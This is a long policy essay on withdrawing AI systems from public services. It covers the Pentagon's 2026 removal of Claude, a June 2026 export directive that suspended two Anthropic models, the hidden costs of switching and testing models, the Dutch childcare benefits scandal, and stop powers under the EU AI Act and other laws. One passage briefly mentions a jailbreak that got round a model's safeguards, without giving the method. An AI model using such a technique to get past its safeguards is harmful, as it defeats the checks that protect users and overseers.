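On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. According to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use* (Werner, 2026), most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.

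Estimates of how long replacing the model would take ranged from minutes to a year and a half, because they covered different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model was simple, and the magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the products then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

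Many users did not want to switch. Some of the staff and contractors who spoke to Reuters, mostly anonymously, thought Claude better than its rivals. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that staff now did some of Claude's data searches by hand in Excel. Others were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Delay could spare an agency from having to rebuild its software twice, but if no settlement came, every office that had waited would reach the deadline with Claude still in place.

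Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work, including all the work on Maven, had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. In October Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's own sources said Claude had been in use until early that month, including in operations against Iran, according to 吳's (2026) Taiwanese account of the BBC report, in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*.

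The Pentagon removed Claude about seven months after the president's order and a month after its own deadline. The evidence that the removal was complete is the department's own statement, and Michael did not say what the 90% measured. If it was a share of separate uses, the remaining 10% could have included some of the most important ones.

Seven months is still much shorter than the 12 to 18 that Saunders expected for certification alone. The Pentagon had advantages that a benefits office would lack. It controls the approval of software for its own networks, so it could give the replacements priority, and Claude kept running while staff prepared them. It also found another supplier within hours of the blacklisting, when OpenAI announced a deal for classified work. OpenAI later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy"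 (NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)).

The speed of the switch doesn't show that the new models work as well as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster. A contractor had earlier complained that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Both are opinions, and Michael had a reason to present the change as a success. The switch was also easier than giving up language models altogether, because other models took over Claude's work.

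### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts reached different conclusions about the designations. On 27 August, six months after the president's order, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

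On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant one. Neither ruling gave the Pentagon a reason to halt the removal. Lin's ruling lifted the ban for other agencies, so an office that had dropped Claude in February could consider reconnecting it in August, though this would mean a second changeover.

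The appeals court also considered how much power a supplier keeps over a model it has already delivered. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". Any public body that runs a model on its own servers is in the same position. The supplier can't switch off that copy remotely, but the copy will age, and the public body will eventually want a new version, for which the supplier will set the terms.

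Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, which would not cover a company that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The Pentagon had months to replace Claude, but Anthropic's customers had no notice when they lost two models in June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend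 access* (2026). It presumably had no quick way to sort users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality checks (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

The government's letter did not give details of its concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and said that the technique it had seen exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. One argument for acting without warning is that, if a model does help attackers, giving customers a month's notice also gives attackers another month to use it.

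The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July through Anthropic's own platforms (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*).

Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption but did not say whether any of them were public services, so it is unclear whether anyone's benefit or hospital appointment depended on either model. The invented office that receives 10,000 claims a week illustrates the possible harm. Its backlog grows by 6,500 claims a week when the AI system stops, so over 18 days it would reach about 16,700. If staff had to decide all of these claims and had time for 500 a week on top of new ones, they would need about 33 weeks to clear them.

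A British office like Joan's would have lost the model overnight, since the directive reached Anthropic at 10:21 pm British time on Friday. Checking users' nationality would not have preserved the office's access, because nearly all its caseworkers are foreign nationals under US law.

### Quick to connect and slow to trust

Connecting a new language model is quick because most work in much the same way. A program sends text and receives text back, so a technician can often switch models in an afternoon by changing the address and the password. Security approval in a public body takes longer. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

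After that, the office still has to find out where the new model goes wrong. Suppose the old and new models each answer 95% of yes-or-no cases correctly, and the office decides 10,000 cases a week. Each model gets 500 wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree. If they make their mistakes on entirely different cases, they disagree on 5% + 5% = 10%, or 1,000 cases a week. (If the mistakes are independent, so that a few overlap by chance, the figure is 950.)

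At the maximum of 1,000 changed decisions a week, the swap corrects 500, but another 500 people get a wrong answer where the old model would have given them the right one. Accuracy stays at 95%. If Joan is one of the people who now get a wrong answer, the corrections to other people's claims don't help her.

Experienced staff make the old model safer than its accuracy alone would. Suppose caseworkers have learned that it misreads handwritten letters, so they check those claims and catch 300 of its 500 weekly mistakes. The new model is equally accurate, also making 500 mistakes a week, but it reads handwriting well and instead confuses the date of an operation with the date of the letter. The old checks catch only 50 of these mistakes, so the number of wrong decisions reaching claimants rises from 200 a week to 450. Kahn similarly worries that people at the Pentagon may keep checking for Claude's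 mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

Testing takes time because mistakes are rare. On a test of 500 cases, a model that is right 95% of the time will usually score between 93% and 97%, so the office could easily miss a drop of one point. To measure accuracy to within half a point, it would need about 7,300 cases. If two caseworkers each spent twenty minutes on every case to agree the right answer, their combined time would equal about two and a half years of work for one person.

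The office can do less work by running the new model on 10,000 past cases and having a caseworker read only those where it disagrees with the old one. That leaves at most 1,000 cases, which would take one person up to nine weeks at twenty minutes a case. The comparison shows which model is more accurate, because on every other case they are both right or both wrong, but it can't reveal the mistakes they share. The office can only do this if it has stored the old model's answers. The Pentagon could have compared the models side by side for months, but a customer who had saved no answers by 12 June could not have started until July.

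### Making a model replaceable

An office can do much of this work before it loses a model. The simplest step is to set up a common interface, a small program that the office owns and that handles every request to a model. It sends medical files and receives summaries in a fixed format. When the model changes, a technician adjusts that one program instead of the links to the payment, post and appeals software. However, someone has to maintain the program, and the office gives up features that only one supplier offers. The interface also makes it easy to connect an untested model.

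The office can also keep its rules outside the model. If it puts the whole benefit law in a prompt and asks whether Joan qualifies, the answer may change when it switches models. The office could instead ask the model only for facts, such as the date of her operation and how long she can stand, and use ordinary code to apply the law. A caseworker can check five facts against a file much faster than she can check a judgement. But a model may still get a fact wrong, and some questions, such as how badly pain limits a person's day, can't be answered in a few fields.

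An office that stores a test set on its own servers can start testing a new model on the first day. The 500 test cases in Joan's office take nine weeks to prepare, and staff must replace some whenever the law changes. A set of that size can reveal a bad model but provides little evidence about how a model performs for small groups. If one claimant in a hundred is deaf, the set will contain about five deaf people.

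The most expensive precaution is a second model that the office has already tested and approved. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes so often. To keep the second model ready, the larger office could send it 500 of the 10,000 weekly claims, so that caseworkers also learn what errors it makes. The office would then have two contracts, two security approvals and two sets of tests to repeat after every update.

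Whether the second model would help depends on why the first one disappeared.

| Second model | Order against one supplier, as in February | Order against particular models, as in June | Order against all US suppliers (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same supplier | Lost too | Available | Lost too |
| A model from another US supplier | Available | Available | Lost too |
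| Another developer's open-weight model on the office's own servers | Available | Available | Probably available |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Such a model protects best against a sudden order, but the office has to buy or rent the computers and employ people who can run them. A model from another supplier may respond slowly during a large withdrawal, when thousands of other customers switch to it on the same morning.

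Joan's office might reasonably decide against a second model. If one costs £150,000 a year and would prevent the £900,000 bill for overtime and temporary staff, it saves money only if the office expects to lose its model more than once every six years. Including what claimants lose while they wait could justify the expense even if the office expected to lose its model less often. For a tool that drafts routine letters, the common interface and a small test set are probably enough, because caseworkers can write the letters themselves for a few weeks.

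## What remains after a system is removed

An office that has removed an AI system still has everything the system added to its files. Suppose Joan's office has permanently stopped using the risk score. While the score was still in use, a letter went out asking her to prove her address, and she missed it because she was staying with her daughter. After fourteen days a program closed her claim and wrote "possible fraud" in her file, though nobody had found any fraud and she had only moved twice in a year.

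### Where one false flag goes

The label "possible fraud" stays in Joan's file after the system is removed, and the next caseworker can't tell it apart from a colleague's note. If Joan applies again, the caseworker will read the label before the surgeon's letter.

Her name was also on the Friday list for the fraud team, which shares the list with the city council that pays her housing benefit. In the council's database, the entry has become "fraud concern, reported by benefits office", with no mention of a score. If the benefits office deletes its label, the council's copy does not change.

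The decision to close Joan's claim stands until somebody reopens it. She may have borrowed to pay her rent in the meantime, and paying her the missing benefit would not cover the interest.

The score has also changed how people work, and these habits are harder to find than lines of code. Caseworkers have got used to asking anyone with two recent addresses for extra proof, and the office still has a "high-risk" queue, which staff now fill by hand.

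The office may then train a new model on its old files. Suppose 5% of claims contain an error, whether or not the claimant moves often. Under the old score, reviewers read 80% of frequent movers' claims but only 10% of everyone else's, and they caught every error in the claims they read. The files therefore show errors in 4% of frequent movers' claims and 0.5% of the others. A model trained on these files would rate frequent movers as eight times as likely to make an error, although the true rates are equal. Every recorded error is real, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem.

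Finally, someone has to correct what the system left behind, but the supplier's contract has ended, the manager who bought the score has left, and the council considers the entry the benefits office's responsibility.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to flag childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent. Frimpong says it was used from 2013 to 2019, but the Ministerie van Financiën, the Dutch finance ministry, wrote in a November 2021 letter that the model went out of use in July 2020.

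The system that automatically marked applications as risky took account of whether the applicant was Dutch, according to *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, a statement from the Dutch data protection authority. The tax authority also held separate records of dual nationality. It should have removed these in 2014 but still had them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.7 million for keeping the records and using them to decide whom to investigate (Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021)).

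The model helped choose whom to check, but the size of the debt came from the law, which the tax authority applied on an all-or-nothing basis until October 2019, with the backing of the country's highest administrative court. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €500 of her own share might have to repay all of it.

Officials' own practices did further damage. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five signs that officials had treated a parent with bias:

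- they stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case;
- they demanded too wide a range of documents;
- they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- they did not ask again when information was missing;
- they refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Officials could do all of these without a model. The dates also suggest that the harm began before the model, since the state's debt relief for the victims covers private debts going back to 2006, seven years earlier. Removing the model sooner would have spared some parents a check, probably foreign parents most of all, but anyone selected for another reason would have faced the same officials and law.

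To recover the childcare benefit it claimed parents owed, the tax authority deducted money from their housing, healthcare and child benefits. Some of the parents were also on a blacklist of suspected tax fraudsters, for which the regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million (Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)). Frimpong cites a parliamentary inquiry that counted about 26,000 wrongly accused families, and an Amnesty International report that youth-protection services took more than 1,600 children from their homes. That count doesn't show how many of the children would have been removed anyway. The government resigned in January 2021.

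### How far redress has come

More than six years after the model went out of use, the state is still compensating parents. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the official progress report, gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award after full assessment | About €40,400 |
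| Debts to public bodies cancelled | About €1.06 billion |
| Objections received | 19,903 |
| Objections settled | 11,200 |
| Parents compensated for additional damage | 3,348 |

The Dutch state has paid more than €1.7 billion in compensation, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Every recognised victim is due at least €30,000, and about 60% received exactly that. These figures cover everyone harmed by the law, the officials or the model, so they do not measure the harm done by the model alone.

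About a third of the victims, some 14,740 parents, did not qualify at the first, quicker check. Officials recognised them in the full assessment, after gathering more information and hearing the parents' own accounts. A search of the files alone would probably have missed many of them.

The slowest part is compensation for further losses, such as a job or a home. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for it, and the government expected about 26,000. It wants to compensate them all by the end of 2027. But according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), SGH, a foundation that handles many of the claims, was completing about 300 a month in September and needed to complete at least 675. At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take about two years. The state had paid €59 million in penalties for late decisions by the end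 of 2025. In June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that such penalties no longer worked as an incentive.

New claims may follow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one affected mother because officials should have foreseen what eight years of recoveries would do to the family. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that other children could not automatically rely on the ruling (Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*).

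The government has also been slow to change its methods. In 2024 the regulator warned that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed" since the inquiry (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)). The warning was about government algorithms in general, so it is not evidence that anyone reused the old model.

### Six kinds of residue

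Frimpong calls what a withdrawn system leaves behind "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds. Joan's office could have all of them.

| Kind | What persists | In Joan's office |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labels the system produced | "Possible fraud" in her file |
| Procedural | Steps that assume the system's output | The high-risk queue |
| Capability | Lost staff skill | Reviewers who can no longer choose claims to check without a score |
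| Equity | Harm to particular people that nobody has repaired | Joan's closed claim and her debt |
| Legitimacy | General distrust | Neighbours who no longer dare to apply |
| Accountability | Repairs that belong to nobody | The entry in the council's database |

*AI Debris* is a conceptual paper with two illustrative cases, the Dutch scandal and a recruiting tool at Amazon. The Amazon tool, developed between 2014 and 2017, marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned it, but no public account describes how it affected hiring afterwards, and Frimpong accepts that any lasting influence is an inference. The Dutch case is far better documented, though mainly on equity, legitimacy and accountability. But it is a weak test of what an AI system leaves behind, because much of the harm came from the law and from officials.

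The paper's more practical contribution is a decommissioning checklist. It has thirteen steps, numbered from 0 to 12, and names the documents that would prove each one:

- **Steps 0 to 2:** define what triggers withdrawal, freeze the record of the system's outputs and the decisions that followed, and write down what the system was for and how staff really used it.
- **Steps 3 to 7:** review incidents and near misses, then check the data, the work routines, staff skills, public trust and harm to particular groups.
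- **Steps 8 and 9:** give people a way to challenge past decisions, and name an officer responsible for the remaining risk.
- **Steps 10 to 12:** carry out the repairs, tell the public, and archive the lessons.

An office should name the responsible officer at the start rather than in step 9, because someone has to order the freeze in step 1 and find the money for the reviews.

Frimpong also recognises that the checklist asks organisations to write down the evidence most likely to be used against them. Few organisations would do so voluntarily, and those that did would probably have the least to hide. Frimpong therefore expects the checklist to work only if regulators or large customers require it and if the rules protect people who report failures in good faith.

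### Correcting the files and reopening decisions

Joan's office can begin by listing every claim the score affected. If the score sent 200 claims a day to reviewers for two years, that is about 100,000 claims. Suppose 5,000 of them ended in a refusal, a closed claim or a demand for repayment. Only those need a new decision straight away. At half an hour each, one person could reread them in about sixteen months, or a team of eight in two months. The other 95,000 need a corrected label, which a program can make.

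For each claim, the office should replace the flag with a note saying that it has withdrawn the flag and why. It should send the same note to everyone who received the flag and ask them to confirm the change. If the council found only a blank in place of the flag, it might assume that a file had failed to load and put the flag back.

The office should reopen the 5,000 decisions without waiting for people to ask, because Joan doesn't know that she had a score. The Dutch scheme relied on applications, which put the work on the parents and brought in many people whom officials did not recognise as victims. But an office that reopens cases unprompted still has to find the people affected. At the end of 2025, Dutch officials had about 360 parents left to assess, some of whom had moved without leaving an address. Joan's office would have this problem more often, because its score singled out people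 who move.

Correcting records does not change a model that has already been trained on them. In two cases the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to delete both data and models. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The commission's 2021 order required it to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models it had built with users' pictures. The 2023 order that barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition also required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same.

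Such orders are based on the principle that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. Both orders were against private companies over images of faces, so they do not bind a benefits office, but the same remedy would suit a model trained on Joan's false flag. To know which models to delete, the office needs a record of which data went into each one.

### Deleting the flag and keeping the proof

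Joan wants the flag gone, but she needs proof that it existed to claim compensation for the harm it caused her. The same conflict arises over nationality data. The Dutch tax authority had no right to use it to judge applications, but an investigator needs it to show that the model selected foreigners more often. Joan's office also can't build a fairer model if it has deleted every old score. If the office knows that reviewers read 80% of movers' claims and 10% of the others, it can divide the recorded error rates of 4% and 0.5% by those shares to get the true rate, which is 5% for both groups.

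Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, none gives a complete account of what an organisation must preserve after a stop. An office can resolve most of the conflict by acting in this order:

1. Copy the scores, logs, letters and decisions, along with the model itself, into a sealed archive that caseworkers cannot open.
2. Correct the working files and everyone else's copies.
3. Notify people and reopen their decisions, using the archive as evidence.
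4. Delete the live model and any model trained on its outputs. The archived copy can't score new claims, but an expert can run Joan's old claim through it to see whether her two addresses caused the flag.
5. Destroy each person's part of the archive once her appeals and claims for compensation have ended.

The archive also creates privacy and security risks. The Dutch tax authority had another tool, the Risk Analysis Model, that combined data on people's debts, relationships and nationality in a form staff could export. The government has since accepted that using the model broke privacy and security rules, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025). A body outside the office, such as an auditor, should therefore control access to the archive and record each use.

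An archive also has to contain the right evidence. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 Dutch parents had received compensation wrongly. Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge of the redress, replied that the mailing records prove only that the tax authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent answered. To find out more, she would have to repeat every full assessment, which she refused to do because it would distress parents and delay the rest of the redress. Joan's archive likewise needs more than proof of posting. It needs her replies, the reason for each decision and the name of whoever made it.

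Staff must be able to find these papers too. Dutch officials once promised parents a "personal file" with nearly every document about all their benefits, but each file took so long to assemble that most requests were left waiting. Since the summer of 2025, officials have been phoning those parents to offer a smaller file with only the documents that matter for the childcare claim, and about a third have asked for it.

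## What the law requires

AI law doesn't require most of the steps a careful office takes to stop a system, such as holding claims at a gate or sealing an archive, though they are good practice. Existing rules either make suppliers build in a way to stop the system, oblige a particular organisation to stop it, or let an authority order a stop. The first kind of rule achieves little on its own, because it doesn't oblige anyone to stop the system.

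### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez looked for all three kinds of rule in forty AI governance instruments and found at least one binding rule in seven of them: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act have rules that apply to a system in operation. The rules in the other four apply to a service or its use. For instance, California's law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for other licensees.

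Thirteen of the forty instruments are US state laws on companion chatbots, and none of them contains a stop requirement. Counting those thirteen as one would raise the share with a binding rule from under 18% to 25%. The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, so it offers little information about benefits law. It also omits Canada's directive on automated decisions and the US government's rules for its own agencies, which matter more to a benefits office than chatbot laws do.

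### Who acts first under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to deployers in the EU, and to those elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Joan's office is British, so we assume here that it is in Dublin instead and that its risk score counts as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed several of the Act's duties.

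| Who | When | What they may or must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person overseeing the score | She judges it necessary | May halt it with the "stop" button (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| The office | It has reason to consider that using the score as instructed may create a risk | Must suspend it and tell the supplier and the authority (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| The supplier | It has reason to consider that the score breaks the Act | Must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it (Article 20) | 2 December 2027 |
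| The national authority | It finds that the score presents a risk and breaks the Act | Must require correction, withdrawal or recall, and step in if that fails (Article 79) | 2 August 2026 |
| The national authority | It finds that the score complies but still presents a risk | Must require measures that remove the risk (Article 82) | 2 August 2026 |

The person overseeing an AI system can be the first to stop it. The European Commission's text of Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the office using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A caseworker who can only override scores one at a time would probably not qualify. But the Act doesn't specify when an overseer must stop the system.

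The first duty to stop falls on the office. "Reason to consider" is a low threshold, and thirty odd-looking scores in one morning might meet it. Deciding what counts as a risk is harder. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the Act borrows the definition from EU product law and applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under product law, a risk is potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Every scoring model makes some mistakes, so the office could tell itself that these thirty were within the normal range.

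The duty to suspend also covers only risks that arise when the office follows the supplier's instructions. If staff had lowered the review threshold against those instructions, the office would have to return to the prescribed use, but Article 26 would not expressly require it to suspend the score. Perez calls such a rule self-judging, because the organisation that runs the system decides whether the duty applies, relying on the supplier's instructions. Australia's Robodebt officials had a favourable legal opinion to show the Ombudsman, so under such a rule they might well have concluded that they had no reason to suspend anything.

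The supplier's duty, by contrast, arises from a breach of the Act. A supplier that believes its score complies has no duty under Article 20 to disable it, even after one office has suspended it over unfair results. Other offices may then keep using the score.

An office can also become the provider without intending to. If the Dublin office put its own name on the score or substantially modified it, the office would take on the provider's duties. The company that trained the model, and may still run it, would owe the office information and reasonable technical access. Perez points out that this can move the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system.

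Articles 20 and 26 specify who must inform whom, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The office could notify everyone on time while its scheduled job kept rescoring claims.

The Act's minimum period for keeping evidence is also short. The office must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Joan might not learn of her score until a year after it closed her claim, and the logs could be gone by then.

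The Act has one much stricter stop rule, for police who use facial recognition or similar tools on recorded material to find a suspect. With a few exceptions, they must ask for permission within 48 hours from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. If permission is refused, they must stop that use at once and delete the personal data linked to it. The duty to suspend a benefits score, by contrast, has no deadline, no named decision-maker and no provision for what the system leaves behind.

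### Whether an authority can switch a system off

Article 14 gives the stop button to the deployer's overseers, so Perez is right that no public authority may use it. But an authority can end a system's use in another way.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, evaluates a system that may present a risk. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires the authority to pay particular attention to vulnerable groups, which would include many benefit claimants. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system.

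A recalled product can stay in use. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the remedy was a software update, and every car stayed on the road. Under the EU definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a recall includes taking an AI system out of service or disabling its use. An earlier draft on Digital Policy Alert covered only the system's return to its provider, which would have made little sense for a scoring system that already runs on the provider's servers.

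An authority can therefore have the Dublin office's score disabled. Perez acknowledges the definition in a footnote but treats the EU's public power as a power over market availability only. That seems too narrow, because a recall order would end the score's use as surely as the button would.

A recall order would take longer, though. The operator could have up to 15 working days after the evaluation to comply, and in that time the system would score another 15,000 claims and send 3,000 of them to reviewers. Only the rule about the button mentions a "safe state", so a recall order need not provide for the people waiting. Perez's objection is therefore strong for an agent doing damage by the minute, but much weaker for a slow harm such as Robodebt, which an order taking effect in three weeks could have shortened by years.

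If the same company supplied the medical summary tool and its underlying language model, the EU's AI Office would usually supervise that company, while the national authority would still supervise the benefits office. A national authority that suspected the company of a breach could ask the AI Office to investigate. Under the EU's amendments, the AI Office would then have up to four months to say whether it would act. If the company refused to make a correction the AI Office had ordered, the Office could fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

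The European Commission can also make a developer withdraw a general-purpose model altogether. That would deal with the worst cases, but every office using the model would lose its summaries at once. The June 2026 directive cut off access to Anthropic's new models in the same way.

Joan can complain to the market surveillance authority herself. The authority only has to take her complaint into account.

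### A grace period until 2030

The stop-button requirement and the duty to suspend will apply from December 2027, sixteen months after the authorities' powers began to apply. Until then, an authority can find few breaches in a benefits-scoring system because most of the rules such a system could break do not apply yet, although most of the Act's outright prohibitions already do.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. If the Dublin office's score is in service before 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the supplier and the office have until 2 August 2030. The extra time also covers later copies of the same product. If a supplier sold the first copy in 2027, an office that bought the same unchanged score in 2029 would also have until August 2030.

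Under the exemption, "this Regulation", apart from its prohibitions, does not apply to the operators of these older high-risk systems until the systems change significantly or the 2030 deadline arrives. Read literally, this removes the authority's power to recall a system as well as the supplier's paperwork duties. An authority might argue for a narrower reading, and data protection law still applies. But for more than three years, the AI Act may offer no general way to order a stop to the systems that public bodies already run.

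The exemption also gives suppliers a reason not to change old systems. A redesign that made the score fairer to people who move could count as a significant change, which would make every duty apply sooner.

### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization gives public authorities the fastest power of the three laws that apply to systems already in operation. The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, without first proving a breach. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

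The science minister may only recommend that developers build in a means of shutting down, so a company that receives an urgent request could have no quick way to obey it. Perez also doubts that anyone is prepared to make such a request, because any agency head can. Most harm in a benefits office would not meet the conditions for a request. A sudden cut in home care like the one in Arkansas might qualify, but a false debt would not. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach, but only after an investigation.

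Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns duties more clearly than any other national instrument Perez examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers must report the incident and help. State agencies may also require a suspension when necessary.

Vietnam also gives older systems 18 months to comply in healthcare, education and finance, and 12 months in other sectors. Unlike the EU, it expressly lets the authority suspend one of these systems during that time if it finds a risk of serious harm.

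### Rules for a government's own systems

According to Perez, no AI-specific US law lets an authority halt a running system. The federal government has instead set a condition on its own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, which covers systems that serve as a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing, an impact assessment and human oversight. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks them.

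This trigger is easier to apply than the EU's, because a missing test is enough and nobody has to show that the score has harmed Joan. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if applying it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The second ground is easiest to meet for the systems an agency can least do without, so an office that had let its manual skills lapse could cite its own dependence as the reason for a waiver. Waivers granted on that ground are therefore a useful sign of where an agency has become unable to stop using a system.

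New York's LOADinG Act, as passed in 2024, required a state agency to stop using a system, and anything it had produced, if an impact assessment found biased or discriminatory results. Amendments in 2025 made the act mainly about disclosure, so the original wording is more useful as a model than as a guide to agencies' current duties. Under that wording, an agency could have avoided having to stop by commissioning a lenient assessment.

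In the UK, MPs have proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres. Perez's survey found no binding AI statute there as of July 2026. None of the instruments in force that Perez examined covers the servers, processors or power supply that AI runs on, so the proposal addresses a real gap. It would do little for Joan, though, because shutting down a whole data centre is a poor way to stop one risk score.

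### Courts and expiry dates

Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's incident data, 28 were based on public law. A court suspended facial recognition in São Paulo's metro stations in 2022. An Italian court held in 2020 that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders was discriminatory and had to change. The Dutch ruling on SyRI went further and ruled against the legislation behind the system.

A court can hear a challenge to a system only if someone knows about the system and has legal grounds to bring a claim. Joan doesn't know about her score, and even if she found out, discrimination law might not help her. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that most such laws protect listed characteristics, such as skin colour, and do not apply to new groupings that an AI system invents if these don't correlate with a listed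 characteristic. "People who moved twice in a year" is such a grouping. Joan would have a better case if she could show that the score mostly picked out, for example, disabled people who had moved in with relatives.

It is hard to get a court to halt a system before trial. In US federal courts, the person asking must show more than a possibility of irreparable harm. A court may also let a flawed system stay in use. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, which scores the risk of reoffending, as long as they observed certain cautions.

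A court order may also cover less than the claimant hoped. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that the first ruling covered only the first ban. A supplier ordered to switch off version 4 of a risk score might likewise argue that version 5 is a different product.

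A sunset clause sets a date on which permission to use a system lapses unless somebody renews it, so the system can be stopped without anyone bringing a legal claim. Under a two-year clause, somebody would have had to sign a renewal of Robodebt in 2018 and explain why income averaging was lawful. Perez describes a technical version, in which processors stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation.

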